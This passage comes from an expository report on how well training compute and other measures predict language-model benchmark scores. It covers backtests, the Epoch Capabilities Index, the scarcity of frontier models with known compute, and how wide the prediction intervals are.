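|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |

Three components together predicted performance better than compute on every task. Ruan and colleagues think this is because amounts of training compute aren't comparable across families. The first component alone did worse than compute on two of the tasks, so a single measure of general capability isn't reliably a better predictor than compute.

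The choice of three components is somewhat suspect because the researchers justify it partly by how well it predicted the held-out models. With four components, the error rises to 18 points on multiplication and 22 on subtraction. However, the researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With those models added to the test, the errors from three components were 6, 6, 11 and 10 points, in the order of the table, compared with 11, 14, 25 and 35 from compute. The advantage therefore held up on models that didn't exist when the researchers chose the method.

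The results were similar on three harder benchmarks. On the most difficult problems in MATH, the RMSE was 5 points for predictions from components and 11 for predictions from compute. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it was 4 and 16. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 3 and 5, though all the models scored low, which left less room for error.

Components can also predict scores for models whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues used only weaker chat models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, which tests models on tasks that take several actions. The RMSE was about 1.5 points. On a second agent benchmark, the error for GPT-4, the only held-out model, was 6 points.

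These forecasts predict some of a model's benchmark scores from its other scores. They show that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which is useful for avoiding an expensive test. A regulator can't use them to predict how capable a planned model will be, because the components can't be measured before training. Estimating the components from compute requires the line that relates the two for the model's family, and finding that line requires smaller models from the same family.

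When smaller models from the same family are available, a forecaster can also give a range for the prediction. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) withheld ten models from the fit, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, but kept smaller members of their families. Nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals contained the observed scores. However, the intervals varied substantially in width between benchmarks, and a wide interval is more likely to contain the score. Because the fit included smaller models from the same families, this test is closer to the developer's situation than to that of an observer facing a completely new family.

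### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the benchmark scores of the best models at a given time, including models from unseen families. They compared six methods, each pairing one of two starting points with one of three ways to predict a score.

The fits start from release date and log compute, with compute adjusted for unbalanced training. The adjustment replaces each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. For example, Llama 3 8B used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a balanced run would reach the same loss with about half that compute.

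One route predicts the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The other two first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo ratings don't saturate as benchmark scores do, but they only have meaning relative to the other models on the site.

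The researchers fitted the direct S-curves and the straight lines only to frontier models, meaning those that no model with less compute (or an earlier date) had beaten. They fitted the second-step S-curves to all models, assuming that frontier models convert general capability into benchmark scores the same way other models do.

The backtest used the 38 models that had an Elo rating, known size and data, and scores on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. As the first section described, they sorted the models by date into four groups and predicted each group from all the earlier ones. These are the average RMSEs for frontier models, on a scale where 0.1 means 10 points:

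| Route to the benchmark score | From log compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted better than compute on both two-step routes, probably because it also tracks improvements in training methods. Compute did better on the direct route, but a difference of 0.006 is tiny for a test this small. Predicting from compute through Elo gave the worst result, even though all the straight-line fits had R² of at least 0.91 on the frontier models.

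Pimpale and colleagues also report an error of 0.102 for log compute over all models, not only the frontier. It is tempting to compare this with 0.119 and conclude that prediction is harder at the frontier. But the two numbers come from different tests:

- For the 0.102 figure, they fitted the S-curve to every model in the earlier groups and scored it on every model in the next group.
- For the 0.119 figure, they fitted the S-curve to frontier models only and scored it on frontier models only, ignoring any group that had none.

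The second figure, 0.119, comes from far fewer models. Based on the parameter and token counts in the paper's appendix, without the adjustment for balance, 11 of the 38 models are on the compute frontier for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most of those 11 are small. Four are from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, and only three used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. So 0.119 is mainly the error for models that did unusually well for their compute, not for the largest models.

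The data also have some odd entries. The appendix gives Qwen2.5-72B a score of 1% on the hardest MATH problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B has 38%. This looks like a failed evaluation. Such a low score adds to the error when every model counts, but the second test leaves it out because it includes only models on the frontier for each benchmark.

Even compute and date aren't compared on quite the same models, since a model can be on the frontier for one and not the other. The ranking of predictors also depends on which models are included. Across all models, date had the highest error of any predictor, at 0.146, compared with 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for the first component, because developers release small and large models in the same month. Date is a much better predictor for the best models available at each time.

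The backtest as a whole also provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, because some of its test periods were only two months long. Every model in it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP by the simple count of operations. The largest non-mixture model, Qwen2.5-72B, used about 7.8 × 10²⁴.

### The SWE-bench forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems, by predicting Elo from release date and then scores from Elo. They couldn't use compute because most developers of leading models no longer publish it. The forecast therefore tests how predictable progress was over time rather than how well compute predicts scores.

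The forecast has two versions. The weak-elicitation version uses results from 17 models, each run with a simple program that gave it a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. The strong-elicitation version adds the best publicly reported results, which often came from programs built for this benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with the simple program and 62% with the best public one.

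The paper, published in February 2025, forecast 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation for January 2026 (rounded to 55% and 85% in its list of contributions). In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in December OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2, so the strong forecast was about 6 points too high. The weak forecast was some 20 points too low compared with the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74%. That agent isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues used and has no 50-message limit, so the setup may explain part of the difference.

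The results depend on who ran the test, so *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a timeline of benchmark results, records developers' own SWE-bench Verified scores separately from independent ones. Even so, the weak forecast was too low and the strong one too high, and the gap between the actual scores was about 7 points instead of the forecast 33. By late 2025, models apparently needed much less help from specialised software to do well. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models.

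An error of 6 points nearly a year ahead is quite good, but it is for only one benchmark and one date. The researchers also reported wide uncertainty, with a central estimate that a strongly elicited model would reach 90% in March 2026 and a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The forecast assumed a maximum score of 100%, which is too high if some problems have faulty tests.

### The upper edge of the scores

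Both approaches above try to predict a particular model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead tried to predict how well the best models at each level of compute will do after post-training. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboards and evaluated about 2,000 more themselves. Most are versions of a few pretrained models that other people have trained further, so the researchers assigned each one the pretraining compute of the model it started from.

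For each benchmark, they fitted a curve estimating the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute don't exceed. The fit penalizes models above the curve more than models below it. A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 to the total penalty, and a model 10 points below adds only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The total is lowest when about 2% of models are above the curve. The curve is a logistic function with an adjustable floor and ceiling.

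The researchers had a good reason not to use the highest score at each level. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate why, but either leaked test questions or overfitting to the benchmark would explain the gap.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest MATH problems, 54% on MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and 42% on GPQA.

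Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary holds for newer models by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models fell at or below it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, that share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models were above the boundary at first.

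This result is less impressive than it sounds because the share can't exceed 100%, so a boundary 30 points too high would have an error of only 2 points. The penalty function is a better check because it also counts how far below the curve the models are. On that measure, the S-curve's error on the next period was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Compute helped, but a good part of what the boundary captures is just the highest benchmark score at the time.

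Zhang and colleagues also did not test extrapolation to new compute levels, because they scored the boundary only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped. Each test covered models released in the following three months. The thousands of models had fewer separate compute values because many shared a base model, and more than 600 were based on Llama 3 8B. In the last period, among base models with at least ten versions, the one with the most compute was probably Qwen2.5 14B, at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

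A tougher test used the newly evaluated models, which run up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The boundaries from the leaderboard were still above nearly all of their scores on every benchmark except MATH, where newer models beat the boundary mainly at the high end of the compute range and models with less compute improved little. The earlier period-by-period test had a similar pattern, with its largest errors in a few groups of models in the middle and upper parts of the range.

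This is the most direct evidence in these studies that predictions fail more often at higher compute, but it comes from one subject, and the "high compute" here is quite modest. None of the 17 base families the paper lists for the new models has more than 34 billion parameters.

The boundary can also look stable from one quarter to the next but move a lot over several years. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary using parameter count instead of compute. For a 13-billion-parameter model, their estimate rose between the start and end of their data from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of this rise comes from extra compute, because developers now train models of that size on far more text. Llama 2 13B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the larger Qwen2.5 72B was trained on 18 trillion.

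They also repeated Ruan and colleagues' decomposition on their own six benchmarks. Three components accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first one's boundary clearly rose with compute. The boundaries of the other two were almost flat. This may help explain the large errors in Ruan and colleagues' compute-based predictions, because models' scores on tasks that depend on the other two components vary for reasons that compute doesn't capture.

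Zhang and colleagues had far fewer data points for the leading commercial models, and relied on public leaderboards and whatever compute figures were available. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, rose clearly with compute. There was no sign that models with more compute did better on the hardest MATH problems or on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They fitted their curves to all the models without holding any back, so even the GPQA result shows only that the curve fits existing frontier models, not that it would have predicted them.

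## Is prediction any better among mid-sized models?

Large prediction errors for the biggest models are weak evidence that compute predicts their capabilities less well, unless the errors for smaller models are clearly lower. The errors often aren't clearly lower for models trained with roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which are mid-sized by 2026 standards. Two models with the same training compute can differ in capability as much as GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

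### One score for models of every size

To compare errors across sizes, a researcher needs a score that neither bottoms out for small models nor tops out for large ones. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It uses the logistic curve from the first section, but with a model's capability C in place of compute, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s:

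score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With s = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, through other models tested on the benchmarks of both.

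Epoch AI doesn't use training compute to fit ECI, so comparing the two isn't circular. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues also measured how fast capability rises with compute within three Meta model families. One unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points, judging by the two models that fix the scale. In ECI points, ten times the compute added about 10 points in the first LLaMA family, 11 in Llama 2 and 7 in Llama 3.1, averaging 9. Across all models with compute estimates, the figure was 12, partly because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training recipes. Ten times the compute should therefore add roughly 9 to 12 points.

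Ho and colleagues could not explain the low figure for Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This is one possible reason, because it would raise the smaller models' scores and flatten the slope.

### Similar compute, different scores

The compute figures below come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, and the scores and 90% intervals come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

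| Model | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 (106.0–117.5) |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 131.0 (125.3–132.4) |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.7 (103.6–118.6) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.1 (122.9–130.7) |
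| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) |

The compute figure for Llama 2 70B is consistent with its reported chip time. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each of which can do at most 312 × 10¹² operations per second. If that figure is right, the chips averaged about 43% of their peak speed, which is normal for a large run.

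Microsoft's Phi-4 used the same compute as Llama 2 70B and scored 17.5 points higher, and their intervals don't overlap. At 9 to 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer using Llama 2's recipe would need 30 to 80 times as much to close that gap. The balance between model size and training data doesn't explain the difference, because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the two models almost the same loss above the floor, 0.23 for Llama 2 70B and 0.24 for Phi-4.

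The training data is a better explanation. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say that most of it was synthetic text written by other models, and they name GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining Phi-4, and calls the model a relatively extreme case. Including that compute would raise Phi-4's expected ECI by only about one point. OpenAI used more compute than that to train GPT-4o, and nobody counts it towards Phi-4.

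Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on American school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting training data, and it beat much larger models.

However, Phi-4 does better than models with a similar ECI on some tests and worse on others. On GPQA it scored 56.1%, ahead of GPT-4o's 50.6%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0%, against 39.4% for GPT-4o and 20.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index probably overstates Phi-4's general ability. A broader set of tests would probably narrow the gap with Llama 2 but is unlikely to close it.

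Phi-4 also came out 17 months after Llama 2, so the comparison mixes the effects of compute and release date. Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, came out only seven weeks after Llama 2. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) lists its compute as 43,500 petaFLOP-days, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with the formula. That is 4.5 times Llama 2 70B's total and should have added 6 to 8 points, but Falcon 180B scored 1.8 points lower.

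The intervals for those two models overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the ECI which was better. Almazrouei and colleagues say that Falcon 180B improved on Llama 2. They could be right, but even the top of Falcon 180B's interval is only 5 points above Llama 2's central score, which is less than the expected gain. Returns also shrank in their own tests. Average performance rose 6.3 points from the 7B model to the 40B with about four times the compute, but only 3.2 points from the 40B to the 180B with about 16 times the compute.

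The last pair is closer to the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 4.9 times the compute of Qwen2.5 72B, which came out eight weeks later, and the two scored within 0.1 points of each other. Compute alone would again have predicted a gap of 6 to 8 points. (The Qwen token count is the one Zhang and colleagues list.)

The Falcon and Llama 3.1 comparisons both have a compute ratio of between 4 and 5 and a gap of about two months between releases. The prediction misses by 8 to 10 points for the pair of smaller models and by 6 to 8 for the larger pair, so these two cases give no sign that size makes prediction worse. GPT-5 and Grok 4 are a similar pair among the largest models. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the compute. But all three pairs are conspicuous failures of prediction, so they can't show how large a typical error is.

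### A line through eleven models

Touvron and colleagues give token counts for eight LLaMA and Llama 2 models, and Almazrouei and colleagues give them for three Falcon models. These eleven models all date from 2023 and range from 4.2 × 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A least-squares line through their ECI scores is

ECI = 100.4 + 9.9 × (log₁₀ C − 23)

The slope of 9.9 points per order of magnitude is close to the average that Ho and colleagues found within families.

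Fitting the line to ten models at a time and predicting the one left out gives an RMSE of 3.9 points. The largest error is for Falcon 180B, which the line overpredicts by 9.1 points. The RMSE for the other ten is 2.9 points. Falcon 180B is also the only model far outside the compute range of the others, so only its prediction requires much extrapolation. People expect this kind of overprediction at the frontier, but here it appears at less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

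Some of the remaining error comes from the index. Llama 2 34B has an ECI of 104.6, a point below the 13B model, although it was trained with 2.6 times the compute. In Touvron and colleagues' tests, the 34B model beat the 13B model in every category except mathematics, seven of eight in all. Meta did not release the 34B model with the others, so few outsiders could have tested it.

Five later models provide a harder test. The second prediction in the table comes from a line that leaves out Falcon 180B.

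| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Predicted from all eleven | Predicted without Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 115.4 | 108.9 | 111.3 |
| Phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 131.0 | 109.5 | 112.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 | 118.2 | 123.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.1 | 119.1 | 125.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | 126.0 | 134.1 |

The first line underpredicts Llama 3.1 405B by only 3 points, even though that model used a full order of magnitude more compute than any model in the fit. For Phi-4, whose compute is well inside the fitted range, the error is 21.5 points. The small error for Llama 3.1 405B is probably luck. Newer training recipes push scores above the line while diminishing returns pull the largest models back down towards it, and here the two effects roughly cancel. Removing one model from the fit changes the 3-point underprediction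 to a 5-point overprediction. Phi-4 has the largest error with or without that model.

A mid-sized model's capabilities are easy to predict from training compute if its recipe resembles those in the fit and was published around the same time. Typical errors among the 2023 models were around 3 points. When a model uses a new recipe, being in the middle of the compute range does little to reduce the error.

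### Slopes on single benchmarks

The ECI smooths over differences between benchmarks, and scores on individual tests are less regular. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots scores on two of these tests against compute. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rises about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that, most models do no better than guessing, and some do worse because they misinterpret the question format.

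On this benchmark, compute is therefore more informative about large models than small ones. Two models trained with 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP would both score near 25%, so predicting 25% for each would be about right without looking at their compute. A fair comparison has to avoid treating such small errors as evidence that compute predicts capabilities well among mid-sized models.

On the hardest problems in MATH, scores rise about 17 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, but Denain describes that trend as much noisier. On both benchmarks, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 score higher than older ones trained with the same compute.

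Abdin and colleagues ran Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 72B through the same test program, and Phi-4 scored 7 points higher on GPQA. Qwen2.5 72B had used about nine times as much training compute, so a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute predicts that Qwen would score 11 to 12 points higher. This one prediction is off by nearly 19 points, which at that slope is equivalent to more than one and a half orders of magnitude of compute.

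Denain also notes that the trends leave out many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. This probably makes the top of the chart look more orderly than it is, since outsiders can't plot a model whose compute is secret, however far from the trend line it would fall.

### What a fair test would need

Comparisons between mid-sized and frontier models often confuse size with position, because only the mid-sized ones have neighbours on both sides. A test that meets the conditions in the first section could go like this:

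1. Take one dataset with published token counts and a common score, such as the ECI, and set aside two groups of targets, for example models between 10^23.5 and 10^24.5 FLOP and models above 10²⁵.
2. For every target, fit a curve only to models released at least six months earlier that used at most a third of its compute. Use the same number of models each time, spread over the same range of compute.
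3. Compare the two groups' errors. Since time, distance and data are equal, any difference that remains should come from size.
4. Predict the mid-range targets a second time, now adding models above them to the fit. The improvement shows how much interpolation helps on its own.

Step 4 is impossible for the top group, so step 2 has to handicap the middle group. The researcher also has to define "top". In 2023, Falcon 180B was the largest openly documented training run, but by absolute compute it now falls short of the top group.

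The ECI is also less certain for smaller models. Epoch AI's staff say that they prioritise testing frontier models, so their coverage of other models is less complete. The 90% interval spans 16 points for Llama 2 7B, 6 for Llama 3.1 405B and about 3 for Grok 4. Some of the prediction error among mid-sized models would therefore be measurement noise, which could hide a real decline in accuracy among the largest models. Epoch AI refits its ECI trend lines on 500 resampled versions of the index, and a matched test could repeat the comparison on each version.

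If prediction errors were twice as large for the largest models as for mid-sized ones, and all errors were independent and normally distributed, a test would need about 15 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Errors for models from the same family tend to go in the same direction, so the number needed is higher.

Meta's three model families allow a crude test of prediction among mid-sized models. In each family, a straight line through two smaller models gives a prediction for the largest, which used 0.7 to 0.9 orders of magnitude more training compute.

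| Family | Models in the fit | Target | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7B, 13B | 65B | 112.4 | 109.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 70B | 125.3 | 113.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 405B | 133.9 | 129.0 | 4.9 |

All three predictions are too high, and the largest model has the middle error. The distances are about equal, but the fits for the first two families are less reliable. Their 7B and 13B models are only 0.27 orders of magnitude apart in compute, so a small error in either score changes the slope of the line a lot. If each fitted score were off by a typical 1 point, the prediction would be off by about 5 points for those families but only 2 for Llama 3.1. This makes the comparison useless as a test of size, which is why step 2 requires the same spread of compute in every fit.

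None of the backtests from the earlier sections has matched groups of mid-sized and top-range targets, so none can answer this question. Ho and colleagues come closest by asking whether better algorithms help more at some levels of compute than at others, which would make an old curve go out of date faster at those levels. They say they had too few frontier models at widely different amounts of compute to test this in detail, but they roughly estimated how much the best models at a given level of compute improved per year. Converted to ECI points, the improvement was about 2 to 7 a year between 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, 10 to 19 between 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and 5 to 10 around 2 × 10²⁵. Above 3 × 10²⁶ it was about 29, but that estimate rests on three models. These figures show no steady change with size, and Ho and colleagues consider this method less reliable than their main one.

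## How few models sit at the frontier, and what does that do to a fitted curve?

Ho and colleagues had only three models above 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and other researchers have few more. The small number of models alone does less harm to a fitted curve than the fact that the large models are bunched together, that several curve shapes fit them equally well, and that one or two models can determine the slope.

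### Counting the models

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP in training. It marked only one figure, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer, although Meta has also published the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Eight of the 33 had no figure. Epoch AI included some of these, such as o1, o3 and the video model Sora, because of how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had. It also listed 22 models that might have reached that threshold but probably had not.

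Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores for seven of the 25 models with a compute figure. It fitted an S-curve for each benchmark to models with known compute, read off the compute that would produce the new model's score, and took the median across benchmarks. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Because these figures are derived from scores, they don't belong in a fit of scores against compute.

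By August 2026 the situation was worse. The table in which Epoch AI pairs training compute with ECI scores has at least 12 separate models above 10²⁵ FLOP, three of them above 10²⁶. Some have several versions, and these are the scores for one version of each:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Accurate within a factor of | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 120.9 |
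| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 144.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 125.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 127.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 130.0 |
| Grok-2 | December 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 130.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 141.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 129.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 150.0 |
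| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 30 | 147.1 |

Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of the twelve whose developer is known to have published its total training compute. The other figures can be very uncertain. For example, the 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a sixth of the newer estimate. Six models that had figures in 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, have none in the newer table.

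The table stops in 2025 because the leading 2026 models have no compute figures. There are none for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark or Grok 4.20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) have figures, but both are below 10²⁵. At least 24 models have a higher ECI than GPT-5, and none of them has a compute figure. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, then 14 months old.

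Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found the same pattern in its yearly AI Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need these figures to calculate compute.

Very large runs are also rare. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that since 2010, a median of three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Developers have good reason to hold back. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says they need to get the algorithms right in smaller experiments before committing to a long and expensive run.

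The same Epoch AI report projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Those projections cover only models with a compute estimate, so secrecy could keep the usable number low even if developers train as many large models as projected.

### What scarcity does to the interval

A straight line fitted to ECI scores and log compute gives a single prediction for a new model. Standard regression theory also says how far off that prediction is likely to be:

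standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − mean)² / Sxx)

Here x₀ is the new model's log compute, n is the number of models in the fit, and "mean" is their average log compute.

- **s** is the typical distance of a model's score from the line. It reflects everything about a model that compute doesn't capture, along with measurement noise.
- **1** stands for the new model's own scatter. Even if the line were known perfectly, the new model would still miss it by about s, and no amount of data removes this.
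- **1/n** is the uncertainty about the height of the line.
- **(x₀ − mean)² / Sxx** is the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the prediction is from the middle of the data. Sxx adds up the squared distances of the fitted models from their mean, so it's large when there are many models or when they are widely spread.

If 20 models are spread evenly on a log scale from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, their mean log₁₀ compute is 24, so a new model at 10²⁶ is 2 orders of magnitude from the mean. Sxx is 7.37, so the sum under the root is 1 + 1/20 + 4/7.37 = 1.59, and the standard error of the prediction is 1.26 s. With only five models over the same range, Sxx falls to 2.5, the sum rises to 1 + 1/5 + 4/2.5 = 2.8, and the standard error rises to 1.67 s.

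A 95% interval around a fitted line extends about 2 standard errors to each side when the sample is large. The multiplier is bigger for small samples because the standard error depends on the scatter around the line, which is itself estimated from the data. Fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom, so five models leave only three for estimating the scatter. The multiplier is then 3.18, compared with 2.10 for 20 models.

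| Models in the fit | Standard error at 10²⁴ | Standard error at 10²⁶ | 95% half-width at 10²⁴ | 95% half-width at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 s | 1.67 s | 3.5 s | 5.3 s |
| 10 | 1.05 s | 1.44 s | 2.4 s | 3.3 s |
| 20 | 1.02 s | 1.26 s | 2.2 s | 2.7 s |
| unlimited | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |

If s is 3 ECI points, about the typical error among the 2023 models in the previous section, the interval at 10²⁶ is ±8 points with 20 models and ±16 with five. The interval with 20 models is only about a third wider than it would be with unlimited data, but it widens quickly below ten models. More than half of the widening from 20 models to five comes from the multiplier, which grows because fewer models give a less certain estimate of how much models scatter.

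The models in Epoch AI's table are less evenly spread than those in this example. Nine of the twelve are below 10²⁶ FLOP, all between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵, a range of less than 0.8 orders of magnitude. Their Sxx is only 0.42, so predicting Grok 4 from those nine gives a 95% half-width of 5.3 s, the same as for five models spread over two orders of magnitude. The scatter, s, is also larger, at 8.6 points, so the prediction for Grok 4 is 164 ± 46. That interval includes its actual score of 147, but it is wide enough to include almost any score a model could get.

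The formula also assumes that a straight line is the right shape and that the compute figures are exact, though for some models they are known only to within a factor of 10 or 30.

### One dataset, several curves

Suppose nine models, spaced a quarter of an order of magnitude apart from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, score 22, 24, 32, 33, 42, 46, 46, 56 and 61% on a benchmark. A researcher could reasonably fit a straight line or an S-curve to these scores. The S-curve could have a ceiling of 100%, or a lower one in case some questions have wrong answer keys. The researcher could also fit a line that changes slope at 10^24.5 FLOP, if they think training methods changed around then.

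| Curve | Typical miss on the nine models | At 10²⁵ | At 10²⁶ | At 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.0 points | 60% | 79% | 99% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 1.9 points | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| S-curve, ceiling 80% | 2.1 points | 59% | 71% | 77% |
| Line with a break at 10^24.5 | 1.8 points | 61% | 87% | 112% |

The misses are almost identical. The broken line's is the smallest, as it should be, since it has more freedom to bend towards the noise. (Anyone who chose the curve by closest fit would end up predicting 112%.)

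At 10²⁶, one order of magnitude beyond the data, the straight line's 95% interval is 79 ± 8, which just about covers the other three predictions. The scarcity of frontier models and the choice of curve therefore matter about equally at that point. At 10²⁷ the interval is ±10, but the S-curve with the low ceiling is 22 points below the line.

Collecting more models in the same size range doesn't help much. With four times as many, the straight line's interval at 10²⁷ would shrink to about ±5, and the researcher would feel more confident. But the line and the low S-curve are still less than a point apart between 10²³ and 10²⁵, so 36 models with a scatter of 2 points can't distinguish them. Choosing between them requires a model beyond that range or outside knowledge, such as how many of the questions are faulty.

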